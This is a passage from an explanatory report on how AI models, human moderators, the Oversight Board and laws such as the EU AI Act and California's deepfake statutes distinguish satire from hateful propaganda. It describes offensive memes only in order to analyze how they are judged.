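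Better models can't settle such disagreements. A platform can reduce them by stating its rule precisely and having people relabel the test memes under that rule, although reasonable people will still disagree about some cases.

### Retrieving similar memes

One way to help a model classify a meme is to show it similar memes that people have already labeled. Software converts each labeled meme into a list of numbers, so that similar memes have similar lists. It then converts the new meme the same way, finds the closest matches and includes them, with their labels, in the model's instructions.

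In a 2026 study, Tripathi and colleagues tried this with eight small open models on collections of harmful, hateful, misogynistic, offensive and sarcastic memes. Retrieved examples raised the models' average macro-F1 from about 56 to 59. The gain was modest, probably in part because a close match can have the opposite label. For example, the nearest match for the hateful gull meme might be the same photograph with the harmless caption about lunch.

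Poorly chosen examples can make a model worse. In Chowdhury and colleagues' study, LLaVA recognized a joke about the Holocaust when given only instructions. After the researchers added three labeled examples, none with this kind of historical reference, LLaVA described the photograph as harmless. The examples were fixed rather than retrieved, but a retrieval system could cause the same problem if its library contained nothing relevant.

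Another approach uses retrieval during training to teach a detector to separate hateful memes from harmless lookalikes, which should help with benign confounders. Saha and colleagues tested one such detector, RGCL. After training on MuPHI, it scored 90.2 on other MuPHI images but averaged only 37.7 on three other collections, so most of what it had learned evidently applied only to MuPHI.

The library can hold patterns from past misjudgments instead of memes. *Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit* (2025) proposes retrieving these patterns so that a model can watch for mistakes it is likely to repeat.

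### Supplying background knowledge

A model that doesn't recognize a symbol may do better with an explanation of it. Tripathi and colleagues built a system that identifies names, objects and symbols in a meme's picture and caption, then looks them up in three databases, which cover general facts, everyday associations and hateful terms. It gives a model this information along with the meme. They also trained the models to separate abusive memes from similar harmless ones and had the system briefly explain each decision.

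The full system raised the eight models' average macro-F1 from about 56 to 69. Removing the background knowledge lowered scores by an average of 7.0 points, compared with 4.6 for removing the extra training and 2.3 for removing the explanations. The background knowledge helped most with hateful and misogynistic memes, while the extra training mattered more for sarcasm.

The exact numbers may be unreliable, because the paper's tables give three different overall scores for the full system with the same LLaVA model. The main comparison was also with models that had no extra training, so part of the 13-point gain may come from learning how the collections' annotators labeled memes.

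More information can also make a model too suspicious. In *Unveiling Covert Toxicity in Multimodal Data via Toxicity Association Graphs* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a model listed ideas that a picture and its text might suggest, then ideas suggested by those, and so on for up to four layers. The system flagged an item if it found an idea from the picture and an idea from the text that would be harmful together.

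In tests on 2,122 harmful image-text pairs that seemed innocent in isolation, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% without the associations and 72% with them. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved less, from 74% to 80%. Llama 3.2 Vision went from 33% to 96%, but that gain is less impressive because every item in the test was harmful, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

The benefit was less clear when the test included harmless material. The open model Gemma 3's accuracy rose from 42% to 55% on the covert collection but fell from 65% to 54% on Hateful Memes, because it flagged more harmless items. A system that follows enough associations would be expected to do this, since almost any picture can be linked to something harmful in a few steps.

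Wu and colleagues argue that missing a toxic item is much worse than flagging a harmless one. Their argument is less convincing if a flag automatically removes a post, since satire often deliberately suggests something unpleasant.

### Reasoning before labeling

Models can also work through a meme before deciding whether it is hateful. Saha and colleagues instructed models to describe the picture and the text separately, explain how they interact, and only then give a verdict. On MuPHI, this raised the open models' scores by an average of 17.5 points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 47.6 to 75.6.

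The same instructions lowered GPT-5.5's score from 81.1 to 77.7. Saha and colleagues suggest that the extra steps corrected the open models' tendency to flag too many harmless images, and that GPT-5.5 did not have this problem. On Hateful Memes, the instructions raised some models' scores and lowered others, including GPT-5.5's, which fell from 71.7 to 68.3. A simpler instruction to reason before answering lowered the scores of six of the seven models on that collection. Asking for more reasoning therefore does not reliably improve detection, at least for real memes.

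Developers can instead train a model to reason well. *ExPO-HM* (2025) trains models to explain a meme before they classify it. *Learn Before You Judge* (September 2026) warns that when a model learns to explain and detect at the same time, the two tasks can interfere with each other, sometimes leaving it worse than a model trained on labels alone. Its method teaches background knowledge, then detection, then the boundary between hateful and harmless memes. The method achieved the best detection results on three public collections.

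Saha and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether this kind of training helps with unfamiliar memes. They first trained three open models on labels. Each model then wrote several explanations for every training meme, and a separate language model scored explanations higher if they used evidence from the meme, connected the picture to the text and supported the verdict. A correct verdict also earned a reward, and further training made high-scoring answers more likely.

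The models were trained on one collection at a time and tested on the others. When the training memes came from MuPHI, the COVID-19 collection or the political collection, scores were higher than with training on labels alone in all 27 tests on other collections, but only by an average of 2.5 points.

Training on the Hateful Memes collection raised scores on that collection by an average of 8.9 points but lowered them in seven of nine tests on other collections. Qwen2.5-VL's score on Hateful Memes rose from 60.4 to 78.5, while its average on the other three collections fell by 9.7 points. Saha and colleagues think inconsistent labels in Hateful Memes may be responsible. If so, the training rewarded the models for finding reasons to agree with questionable labels, and those reasons did not apply to other memes.

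## Do human reviewers judge satire better?

People can judge satire better than software can if they know the background and have time to think. On the Hateful Memes test, for example, trained non-experts did clearly better than GPT-5.5. But moderators at a large platform often lack the background or the time, and people who have both still disagree about some jokes.

Much of the public evidence about moderators' mistakes comes from the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but it only has to respond to the Board's policy recommendations. The Board's cases show in unusual detail how particular mistakes happened, but not how often moderators are wrong, because the Board selects cases that raise difficult questions or reveal a failure.

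### The "Two Buttons" meme

In a popular meme, a sweating cartoon character can't decide which of two red buttons to press. On December 24, 2020, a Facebook user in the United States posted a version with a Turkish flag in place of the character's face. One button was labeled with the claim that the Armenian genocide was a lie, and the other with the claim that the Armenians were terrorists who deserved it.

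According to the Oversight Board's *“Two buttons” meme* (2021), a user in Sri Lanka reported the comment, and two moderators reached different conclusions about it. One classed it as hate speech, while the other decided it broke a separate rule against mocking victims of serious harm. Facebook removed it the same day under the second rule. When the commenter appealed, the company kept the comment down but concluded that the hate speech rule applied instead, and it didn't tell the commenter about the change.

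Facebook assessed the buttons one at a time. It didn't consider denial of the Armenian genocide a direct attack on Armenians, and its ban on Holocaust denial didn't cover other genocides. Facebook thought the second button did break its rules, by calling Armenians criminals because of their ethnicity and nationality. It let people repeat hate speech to condemn it, but only if they made that intention clear. It argued that the sweating character could be condemning the two statements or embracing them.

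A majority of the Board looked at the meme as a whole. The format usually puts two options side by side to expose a contradiction, in this case between saying that the genocide never happened and saying that its victims deserved it. The flag attributed both positions to the Turkish government, and the user had added a thinking-face emoji, which people often use sarcastically. The majority concluded that the comment criticized the government in support of Armenians, so removing it did nothing to protect them. The majority also thought satire would lose some of its effect if people had to state what they meant.

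The minority agreed that Facebook should protect satire but wasn't convinced that this was satire. They thought the user might have believed the statements and hadn't properly explained the joke in the appeal. They held that satire can be ambiguous but must make clear whom it is attacking. They also thought the words could damage the self-respect of the victims' descendants and increase the risk of discrimination against Armenians.

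The majority's interpretation is more convincing, because a person who sincerely held both views would have little reason to draw Turkey sweating over the choice between them. But that interpretation depends on knowing the meme's format, and someone who has never seen it would see only a flag and two hateful sentences.

### Time and local knowledge

The Board had far more help than the two moderators. It commissioned research from an institute with a team of more than 50 social scientists and got advice from a language services company. It also received 23 public comments, including one from a descendant of genocide victims and one from a former content moderator.

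It recommended that Facebook let moderators consult the company's local teams about cultural background, and give them enough time to do so. It also wanted Facebook to encourage moderators to investigate further, or pass a case on, when they weren't sure whether a meme was satirical. Finally, it recommended letting users state in an appeal that their post was satire, and giving those appeals priority for human review.

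In June 2021, Meta agreed to give its regional teams and specialists a new framework for assessing satire (Meta, 2023). In more than 20 consultations, academics, journalists, comedians and others had told the company that satire is highly subjective and that people with the right cultural knowledge should review it. But Meta wasn't ready to extend the framework to its ordinary moderators, because passing on more possible satire could slow down their reviews and take attention away from the most severe violations.

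Consulting a local team can add a lot of time to moderation. Suppose an ordinary review takes one minute and a review that involves a local team takes 20. If moderators consulted the local team about 5 posts in every 100, the total time would rise from 100 minutes to 195. A platform could save time by consulting only about doubtful posts, but a moderator who doesn't recognize a meme may not realize that there is anything to doubt.

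Meta later reported that it had carried out the recommendation on satire. In *Elon Musk Satire*, the Oversight Board objected that the company hadn't published anything that would let others verify this.

### The Squidward meme

On September 8, 2020, an Instagram user posted a picture of Squidward, a character from the children's cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, with a speech bubble that promised fun facts about the Holocaust. The "facts" were familiar Holocaust denial claims about the number of victims and the crematoria at Auschwitz. Users reported the post six times. The Oversight Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024) describes what happened to the reports.

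| Date | What Meta did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September–October 2020 | Automated systems handled three reports | They either found no violation or closed the report |
| October 7, 2020 | A human reviewer assessed a fourth report | No violation |
| October 12, 2020 | Meta explicitly banned Holocaust denial | The post stayed up |
| After the ban | An automated system closed a fifth report | The post stayed up |
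| May 25, 2023 | A human reviewer assessed a sixth report | No violation |
| May 2023 | An automated system closed the user's appeal | The post stayed up |
| After the Board took the case | Meta reviewed the post again | Meta removed it |

The first human reviewer may have followed the rules correctly. Meta told the Board that it wouldn't have removed a post for Holocaust denial alone before October 12, 2020. The Board disagreed, arguing that an older ban on mocking hate crimes and their victims already covered the post, although that ban didn't mention Holocaust denial.

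The second human reviewer left the cartoon up despite an explicit ban, and Meta accepts that this was wrong. The reason is unknown because Meta doesn't require its ordinary reviewers to record why they leave a post up. The reviewer could have mistaken the cartoon for a harmless joke, failed to recognize the claims, or not read the whole speech bubble.

After Meta removed the post, its author told the Board that he or she was a comedian parodying the beliefs of the far right. The Board found no sign of this. The meme repeated deniers' usual claims without exaggerating them, and it looked like other cartoon memes that attack Jewish people. The post's hashtags seemed designed to attract more viewers. When people objected in the comments, the author had replied that the claims were "real history".

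The poster's reply when challenged is the strongest evidence of intent, because an unexaggerated parody of Holocaust denial would contain the same claims as the real thing. The reply isn't quite conclusive, since a comedian might stay in character. But a platform can't reasonably base an exception on an intention that doesn't show in the post or the discussion below it.

Meta had begun closing some reports automatically in 2020 because the pandemic left it with fewer human reviewers. The Board was concerned that the system still closed an appeal more than three years later. In its *Holocaust Denial Post* (2024), Meta replied that it no longer used automation to make up for pandemic shortages, and that "COVID-19" was now only an internal label. But software still handled some appeals. Meta uses audience size to help decide which appeals people should review first, and the Squidward post had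 fewer than 500 views.

Meta couldn't tell the Board how accurately it enforced the ban on Holocaust denial. Its reviewers marked violations as hate speech without recording the type. The company said that using one label for all harmful stereotypes improved its classifiers, but it agreed to analyze its accuracy on Holocaust denial separately.

### Wrongly removed satire and missed hate

In 2024, the Board published two decisions about satire that Meta had wrongly removed. The first concerned a post containing a fictional discussion on X, in which a user defended the Ku Klux Klan and Hitler, and Elon Musk replied, "Looking into this." The post's author wanted to criticize Musk for engaging with extremists. Meta had removed the post under its rules on dangerous organizations and individuals.

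In the second case, a Facebook user put the faces of Kamala Harris and Tim Walz, the Democratic candidates for president and vice president, on a poster for the comedy film *Dumb and Dumber*, in which the two figures pinch each other's nipples through their clothes. Meta removed the image as a degrading sexual picture. The Oversight Board called it commonplace political satire that was "instantly recognizable as such", and warned that mistakes like this could suppress criticism of candidates during an election.

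Meta restored both posts after the Board asked about them. It's unclear from the decisions whether a person or a program had removed the posts, so the removals aren't clear evidence of human error. Both seem to have resulted from matching one detail to a rule, a forbidden name in one case and a gesture in the other. Meta said it restored the poster because pinching someone through clothing isn't sexual activity, so a slightly cruder caricature might have stayed down, however obvious the satire was.

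Human reviewers made the mistakes in the Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026), which covers two posts from May 2025. In the first, a Brazilian user posted a dubbed scene from the comedy *The Hangover* in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. Text on the video labeled the men as the football clubs Barcelona and Real Madrid and referred to boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football. The caption was a monkey emoji. The joke compared young Brazilian players, many of whom are Black, to monkeys. The second post was a comment on an Irish video condemning racism. The commenter used monkey emojis to refer to Black people and looked forward to having fun with them in the street.

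Twelve people reported the Brazilian post and 62 reported the Irish comment, but Meta didn't prioritize either for human review. On appeal, human reviewers left both up. Meta later blamed ambiguous context, incomplete reviews, misapplied guidance and technical problems. One technical problem had sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese.

The emoji alone proves little. In a sample of popular posts, the Board found that people mostly used it with monkey videos, memes and lighthearted pranks, and that some apparently Black users used it in jokes about themselves. Meta already told its reviewers to consider the whole post and the discussion around it. The Irish comment appeared directly below a video about racial abuse, so the reviewer needed no specialist knowledge to understand it. The Brazilian joke was harder to understand for anyone who didn't know that football fans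 have often directed monkey insults at Black players.

Meta told the Board that it now uses large language models for a second opinion on some moderation decisions, mainly for posts it has already flagged for removal. This might keep some satire from being removed, but it wouldn't catch a hateful joke that the first check had missed. Since January 2025, Meta has generally waited for a report from a user or a partner organization before removing hateful posts. It therefore relies more on people to report hateful jokes, and they may be less likely to report one they find funny.

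Some of the hate that Meta misses is overt. The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil*, another 2026 decision, concerns a picture of the two laughing together. The caption accused Jews of enabling all the evil in the world and of blackmailing politicians. Meta left the post up until the Board raised it. The Board did not describe the image as humor, and it isn't clear that a person at Meta had reviewed it before then. In the Oversight Board's *Hateful memes video montage* (2024), the user's caption acknowledged that Meta would probably remove the video for hate speech, but Meta did so only after the Board took the case.

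### A deepfake with two possible targets

In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a realistic deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person, of a Labour Party councillor in Scotland. The video made her appear to welcome refugees even if they commit rape, because white people do too. The councillor and another user reported the video, then appealed when Meta left it up. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), nobody at Meta looked at the video in response to the reports or appeals.

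The company examined the video after the Board selected the case and decided to leave it up. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) explains that it understood the line as a claim about some refugees, not all or most of them. It also thought the video seemed "intended for comedic effect" and was therefore unlikely to deceive the public about an important matter.

In September 2026, a majority of the Board ruled that the video was hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of serious sexual crimes. A minority thought the video targeted the politician's supposed views, and also argued that the threshold for removal should be higher because it was political speech.

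Both interpretations are plausible, since a joke can have two targets. The video ridicules the councillor for being willing to excuse rape, but the ridicule works best on viewers who already think of refugees as likely rapists. A defender of the minority's view could reply that the line is hypothetical and that satirists often exaggerate what their opponents would tolerate.

The "Two Buttons" meme also attributed offensive statements to a political opponent. But nobody would have mistaken the cartoon for a recording of the Turkish government, and the Board's majority in that case relied on the government's actual position on the genocide. The deepfake's creator invented a position and made it look as though the councillor had expressed it.

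Although the Board had plenty of time to consider the case, its members also disagreed about what Meta should have done if the video had not been hateful. The majority wanted a label warning of high-risk AI content. One minority preferred a milder label, while another would have removed the video as misinformation because the harm was so serious.

### Proposals for clearer policies

More precise policies might reduce some of these disputes. *Humour as an online safety issue* (Matamoros-Fernández, Bartolo and Troynar, 2023) compared the rules of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok. All four gave satire and parody special protection, but none properly defined either term or explained how it treated ironic hate speech. Facebook's rules covered humor most thoroughly, for example by banning mockery of hate crime victims. The other platforms' examples were mostly of open hate, so it was unclear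 how moderators should treat jokes that demean a group.

Facebook funded the underlying research through a competitive grant. This is relevant because Facebook came out best in the comparison, although the researchers also criticize the company and declared no competing interests.

They propose clearer definitions of satire, parody and irony, and want platforms to consult the people whom hateful jokes affect most. Most contentiously, they propose that moderators consider who is joking about whom. They argue that jokes that demean historically marginalized groups can cause harm through repetition, whatever the teller intends, and that the teller's social position affects how much harm the jokes do. Their examples include white YouTube performers in blackface and TikTok videos that blamed people of Asian descent for COVID-19.

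Participants in Meta's 2021 consultations on satire made a similar point, saying that true satire doesn't "punch down", or mock people with less power. But this test is hard to apply when a joke has more than one target. Matamoros-Fernández and her colleagues discuss a 2018 cartoon of the American tennis player Serena Williams losing her temper with an umpire. They think it criticized a celebrity's behavior while also drawing on a racist and sexist stereotype of Black women. The deepfake of the Scottish councillor likewise ridiculed an elected official and demeaned refugees.

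The proposal also requires information that moderators often don't have. An account may not reveal its owner's race, sex or social class, and a platform that tried to guess would create a privacy problem. Even with that information, moderators would have to decide which differences in power mattered, and they could excuse mockery of people they dislike. Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues accept that moderators could probably apply their approach only case by case.

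Their suggestion that platforms use remedies besides removal is easier to adopt. A platform could label a post, recommend it to fewer people or turn off sharing. A mistaken label usually harms a satirist less than a mistaken removal. However, the researchers point out that outsiders can't easily check whether a platform is quietly reducing a post's audience.

### How far people agree about jokes

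Studies in which several people rate the same jokes under the same instructions can show how much they still disagree. For *When Jokes Cross the Line* (2026), a study of short YouTube videos, annotators learned formal definitions and discussed borderline cases. It reports agreement scores (1 would be perfect) of 0.61 for whether a video contained humor, 0.72 for whether the humor was ordinary or dark, and 0.83 for the type of target. In *D-HUMOR* (2025), a study of memes, agreement among trained annotators was 0.70 on whether a meme was dark humor and 0.59 on how intense it was.

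These scores are fairly high, partly because the annotators had learned the same definitions. They could agree that a joke fitted the definition of dark humor without agreeing on whether to remove it. The community members who judged posts containing reclaimed slurs for Chance and colleagues agreed much less. They were asked whether a filter should report the post, which is closer to the question a moderator answers.

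Age and sex also affect how people rate jokes. *Don't Take it Personally* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) analyzed ratings of 10,000 short texts by 1,821 Americans, with about 20 ratings per text. Men and women were equally good at recognizing that a text was meant as a joke, and each group mislabeled just under 4% of a set of jokes as not humorous. Age groups did not differ significantly either.

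The groups differed more on what they thought of the jokes. Women tended to find them less funny and more offensive. Men's average humor rating was higher than women's for 53% of the texts, but their average rating for personal offense was higher for only 41%, where 50% would mean no difference. Raters over 40 tended to give higher offense ratings than younger ones, and those aged 56 to 70 were the most likely to give the maximum rating. A team of young moderators might therefore find a joke less offensive than many of the platform's users do.

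The relationship between humor and offense also differed between men and women. Among men, how offensive they found a joke in general was almost unrelated to how funny they found it, but those who were personally offended tended to find it less funny. Among women, both kinds of offense went with lower humor ratings. Most of the differences between men and women were small on average, but they could be large for a single joke. In one, the speaker claims to help blind children, then explains that "blind" is a verb. Women gave it an average offense rating of 2.2 on a scale that went up to 5, and men gave it 0.17. Some jokes offended men more than women, as jokes about religion generally did.

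Research on politics and offense has mostly used offensive posts instead of jokes. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), people who scored higher on a measure of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, while people who were more concerned about the harm of hate speech rated them as more offensive. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), Americans predicted what members of other political groups would find offensive. Democrats and independents agreed fairly well with each other but were poor at predicting what offended Republicans. A review team made up only of Democrats and independents could therefore agree on its ratings and still misjudge what Republicans find offensive.

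The same problem may be worse for political humor, because people need to know what a joke is criticizing before they can judge it. *IRON-Meme* (2026), a study of mostly English-language memes about American politics, calls interpreting them "inherently subjective" and notes that annotators' background beliefs affect how they do it.

Researchers often settle such disagreements by majority vote. Sharshar and colleagues, for example, had seven people label each joke as harmful or harmless without discussing it. A joke that four of them call harmful gets the same label as one that all seven call harmful.

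### Which mistakes more time could prevent

Many of the mistakes in the Board's cases were avoidable. Meta and the Board agreed on what should happen to the Musk post, the Harris-Walz poster, the Squidward meme, the monkey emojis and the antisemitic image once somebody had examined them properly. A Portuguese speaker would have been more likely to understand the Brazilian video, and reading the comments would have undermined any claim that the Squidward meme was a parody. But giving moderators more time wouldn't have helped with the reports that software closed before anyone saw them.

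People who had time, expert advice and detailed rules still disagreed about the "Two Buttons" meme and the councillor deepfake. With the meme, they disagreed about what the author meant. Asking the author might have helped, although people who post propaganda can also claim it was satire. With the deepfake, knowing the author's intention would not have settled whether a joke about a politician's views was also an attack on refugees.

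When a disagreement like this remains, a platform has to decide who should bear the harm from possible mistakes. Facebook's rules allowed it to remove a post if the author's intention was unclear, which put that harm on satirists. If it had left up every post that could plausibly be satire, more of the harm would have fallen on the people whom hateful jokes attack. Asking more reviewers, including members of the group concerned, would better show how divided opinion is, but someone would still have to decide what to do when the reviewers were almost evenly split.

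## How do platform rules and laws separate satire from propaganda?

Platform rules and laws rely mainly on three tests to separate satire from propaganda: a joke's content, whether its maker discloses that AI produced it, and who is behind it. Each test catches some propaganda, but none is reliable, partly because a work can be both satire and propaganda. For example, the cartoon videos that a group in Tehran made to ridicule the American president during the 2026 war with Iran were satire by most definitions, but the Canadian government concluded that they were also an Iranian information operation.

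### What the joke says

Meta added a satire exception to its published rules after the Oversight Board's 2021 decision on the "Two Buttons" meme. The exception covers the rules on hate speech and dangerous organizations. A post that would otherwise break those rules can stay up if the offending elements are the object of the satire, or if the post attributes them to someone else in order to mock or criticize them. A comedian can therefore voice a bigot's opinions to ridicule the bigot, but humor alone doesn't exempt a post that uses those opinions to ridicule the bigot's victims.

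YouTube's harassment rules include an exception for insults in scripted satire, stand-up comedy and songs, but it doesn't cover people who harass someone and then claim to be joking. X allows parody accounts that identify themselves as parody in the account name. The label helps readers work out who is speaking, but a moderator still has to decide what a joke is mocking to judge whether the post is hateful.

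These exceptions are meant to prevent false positives, so they don't help catch hateful jokes that don't seem to break a rule. Many such jokes are dogwhistles, messages that sound harmless to most people but have a second, usually hostile, meaning for those who know the code. About forty Croatian-speaking moderators allowed a cartoon that portrayed ethnic Serbs as rats, apparently because they thought Meta's rule required an explicit comparison.

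### Coded jokes in British and European law

In England and Wales, prosecutors in a racial hatred case must show that the words were threatening, abusive or insulting, and that the author meant to stir up racial hatred or was likely to do so. Claiming to be joking doesn't help much when the words are plain. After the riots of summer 2024, a judge rejected one man's claim that his posts about the disorder were "dark humour" and jailed him for stirring up racial hatred.

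Coded language is much harder to punish. *Miller v Turner* (2023), a High Court libel and harassment case, shows how high the threshold is, although it didn't involve jokes. The judge noticed macabre imagery and a casual use of antisemitic tropes, which together gave off "a discernible signal". She accepted that harassment "by batsqueak or dogwhistle" could be unlawful in principle, but found too little of it and dismissed the claim. A court that requires an obvious signal will miss most dogwhistles, because they are designed to be hard for outsiders to recognize.

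Judges have good reason to be cautious about punishing hidden meanings, because people could find one in almost anything an opponent said. In *Erlam v Rahman* (2015), a case about a disputed election, the judge found that a supposedly coded racist statement was innocent and that the code existed only in the complainant's mind.

Courts can recognize irony when they have enough context. In 2012, the press was speculating about an unnamed politician accused of child abuse. Sally Bercow, the wife of the Speaker of the House of Commons, asked on Twitter why Lord McAlpine was trending, adding "innocent face". The accusation against McAlpine was false, and he sued. Bercow said her question was neutral, but in *McAlpine v Bercow* (2013) the judge ruled that the added words were insincere and ironic, and that the tweet was defamatory.

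That case involved one short message, one news story and one injured person. With a joke about an ethnic group, there is usually no one who can sue for libel in England, because the law doesn't allow claims by large groups. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to remove illegal content quickly once they know about it, but this duty doesn't cover a coded joke that breaks no law.

The rules for television are stricter. The regulator Ofcom received 8,867 complaints after the actor Laurence Fox made sexually demeaning remarks about the journalist Ava Evans on air while the presenter laughed along. In 2024 it ruled that the program had broken the broadcasting code. The same remarks would probably have been legal on a social network.

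The European Court of Human Rights also considers whom a joke attacks. Jean-Marie Le Pen, a French far-right politician, used a verb that means both "to fly" and "to steal" to imply that Roma people are natural thieves. French courts fined him, and in 2017 the European court rejected his argument that this was just a pun. But in *Telo de Abreu v. Portugal* (2022), it sided with a local councillor whom Portuguese courts had fined for publishing cartoons that showed a female opponent as a half-dressed pig. The court regretted the sexist stereotype but considered the cartoons part of a political debate, and worried that criminal penalties would discourage satire.

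The different rulings are defensible because the first joke attacked people for their ethnicity and the second attacked a politician. But the second ruling still exposes women in politics to sexual ridicule that may discourage others from running for office.

The United Nations' Rabat Plan of Action, a set of guidelines on incitement to hatred, considers the political context, the speaker's status and intent, the content and form of the speech, how far it spreads, and how likely it is to cause harm. This works better for jokes than judging the words alone, but a speaker with plausible deniability can still dispute the intent. Reformers also suggest teaching people to recognize coded messages. This could help people who pass on a dogwhistle without noticing it, but not those who share it because they understand the code.

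### Labels for AI-made satire in the European Union

A labeling rule seems to avoid these arguments, since a platform or regulator doesn't have to interpret a joke to know that AI made it. The European Union's labeling duties began to apply on August 2, 2026, according to *Labelling requirements under the AI Act* (2026) by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Reed Smith's *Always read the label*.

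The European Commission (2026) published guidelines on these duties in July. They treat AI-made images, audio and video as a deepfake if they closely resemble people, objects, places or events that exist or plausibly could, and would falsely appear authentic to somebody. The maker doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. If the maker can foresee that children or people who know little about AI will see the work, it may count as a deepfake if it would fool them.

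People who make deepfakes for "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works must still disclose the use of AI, but they can do it in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A small notice might be enough where an ordinary deepfake would need a more prominent one.

| AI-made content | Treatment under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| A cartoon version of an existing picture of a historical event | Not a deepfake, so no deepfake label |
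| An altered image of a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock a policy | Deepfake with the lighter duty |
| An image of celebrities doing things they never did, with no satirical purpose | Deepfake with the ordinary duty |
| A realistic video of Holocaust scenes on public social media | Deepfake with the ordinary duty |

The European Commission interprets the word "evidently" strictly, so a work whose nature is unclear to its audience doesn't qualify. Relevant clues include a typically satirical style, such as exaggeration, and a setting that people associate with comedy. If a deepfake is both creative and informative, the informative side prevails and the ordinary duty applies.

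If a comedy site published a deepfake of a finance minister announcing a tax on rainbows, viewers would see the joke, so a discreet notice would be enough. If the minister instead announced a slightly harsher version of a real pension cut, in what looked like a news studio, the satire might be sharper but less evident, and the site would need an ordinary label. This is a sensible protection against deception, but it puts the most prominent label on the subtle kind of parody that The Onion defended, which a label would damage most.

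The guidelines aren't legally binding, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, and courts may interpret the Act differently. Several kinds of ironic propaganda would also fall outside the deepfake rule. It doesn't apply to private individuals who make a meme for fun, and it doesn't hold makers responsible for every later copy, since they only have to consider the audience they could reasonably foresee. A separate duty covers AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. That duty has no provision for satire, and it doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility.

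The largest gap is cartoons. A hateful cartoon that nobody could mistake for a photograph isn't a deepfake, so this rule doesn't require its maker to label it. Even with a perfect label, viewers would learn only how the picture was made. They would still have to work out what its maker wanted them to believe, and on whose behalf.

### Parody labels and *Kohls v. Bonta*

In the United States, the constitutional right to free speech limits government power to require labels on satire. The leading dispute began on July 26, 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", published an imitation campaign ad. In it, an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". According to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, Kohls had about 360,000 YouTube subscribers and the video's title included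 the word "PARODY".

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal" (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). On September 17, he signed two laws on election deepfakes. Kohls's lawyers say they sued within minutes (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, 2024, *Kohls v. Bonta*). The satirical website The Babylon Bee and Elon Musk's company X later brought similar cases.

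One of the laws, AB 2839, applied to people who posted deceptive material. It covered realistic fakes of candidates or elected officials that were likely to damage a candidate's reputation or chances, and fakes that could undermine confidence in an election result. Anyone who received such a fake could sue. Satire and parody were legal only with a notice that the material had been manipulated for that purpose. The other law, AB 2655, would have made platforms block some deceptive election content and label more of it, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*.

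Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". On August 29, 2025, he ruled the whole law unconstitutional in *Kohls v. Bonta*. He first reasoned that the law treated speech unequally because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. An invented video of a senator taking a bribe could be illegal, while one of the same senator rescuing a child would not be.

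American courts apply a demanding test called strict scrutiny to laws that treat speech differently because of its content or viewpoint. The government must show that the law protects a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Mendez accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. But he thought the state could have used narrower measures, such as limiting the law to lies about when and where to vote, or letting only injured candidates sue.

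Mendez also favored answering deepfakes with fact-checking and counter-speech, and cited X's crowdsourced Community Notes and its chatbot Grok as tools already in use. California's expert had warned that deepfakes spread too fast for a government to counteract them. But under strict scrutiny, California had to prove that the alternatives would fail, and Mendez found that it hadn't seriously explored them.

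California also argued that the law wouldn't apply to the plaintiffs' videos, because genuine parody isn't presented as an authentic record. Mendez disagreed, because ordinary people had mistaken the videos for real ones and the state itself had argued earlier that a voter might have believed the Harris ad. A law against realistic fakes will therefore cover a lot of parody.

The required notice would have filled the entire screen for many videos, and Mendez concluded that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". His objection to the notice's size is convincing. His claim that a disclaimer ruins the joke is less convincing, because Kohls had already labeled his own video as parody and it still drew a large audience. But Kohls chose that word and where to put it, while California would have dictated the wording and format. Mendez considered any such requirement an imposition on creative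 expression, so an American court might reject even a small notice like the one the EU allows.

A court struck down AB 2655 in a separate ruling in August 2025. *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta* (2026), from the legal group WLF, explains that the ruling rested on Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026. Liberty Justice Center's *Rob Bonta Vows to Protect Californians From Thinking Satire is Real* (2026) identifies AB 2655 as the law under appeal. The ruling against AB 2839 bars California from enforcing that law against the plaintiffs.

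Shapanka's *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* found no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states, so a satirist whose video spreads across the country may have to consider several conflicting laws. Kohls has also challenged a Minnesota law on election deepfakes.

### Who made the Lego-style videos?

Some propaganda deceives mainly by hiding who produced it. During the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, a group called Explosive Media published AI-made cartoons in the style of Lego figures, usually set to English-language rap. *Slopaganda Comes of Age* (Al Yafai, 2026) describes one in which a toy Donald Trump gambles in a casino, drifts over a graveyard of American ships and sinks into a pile of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

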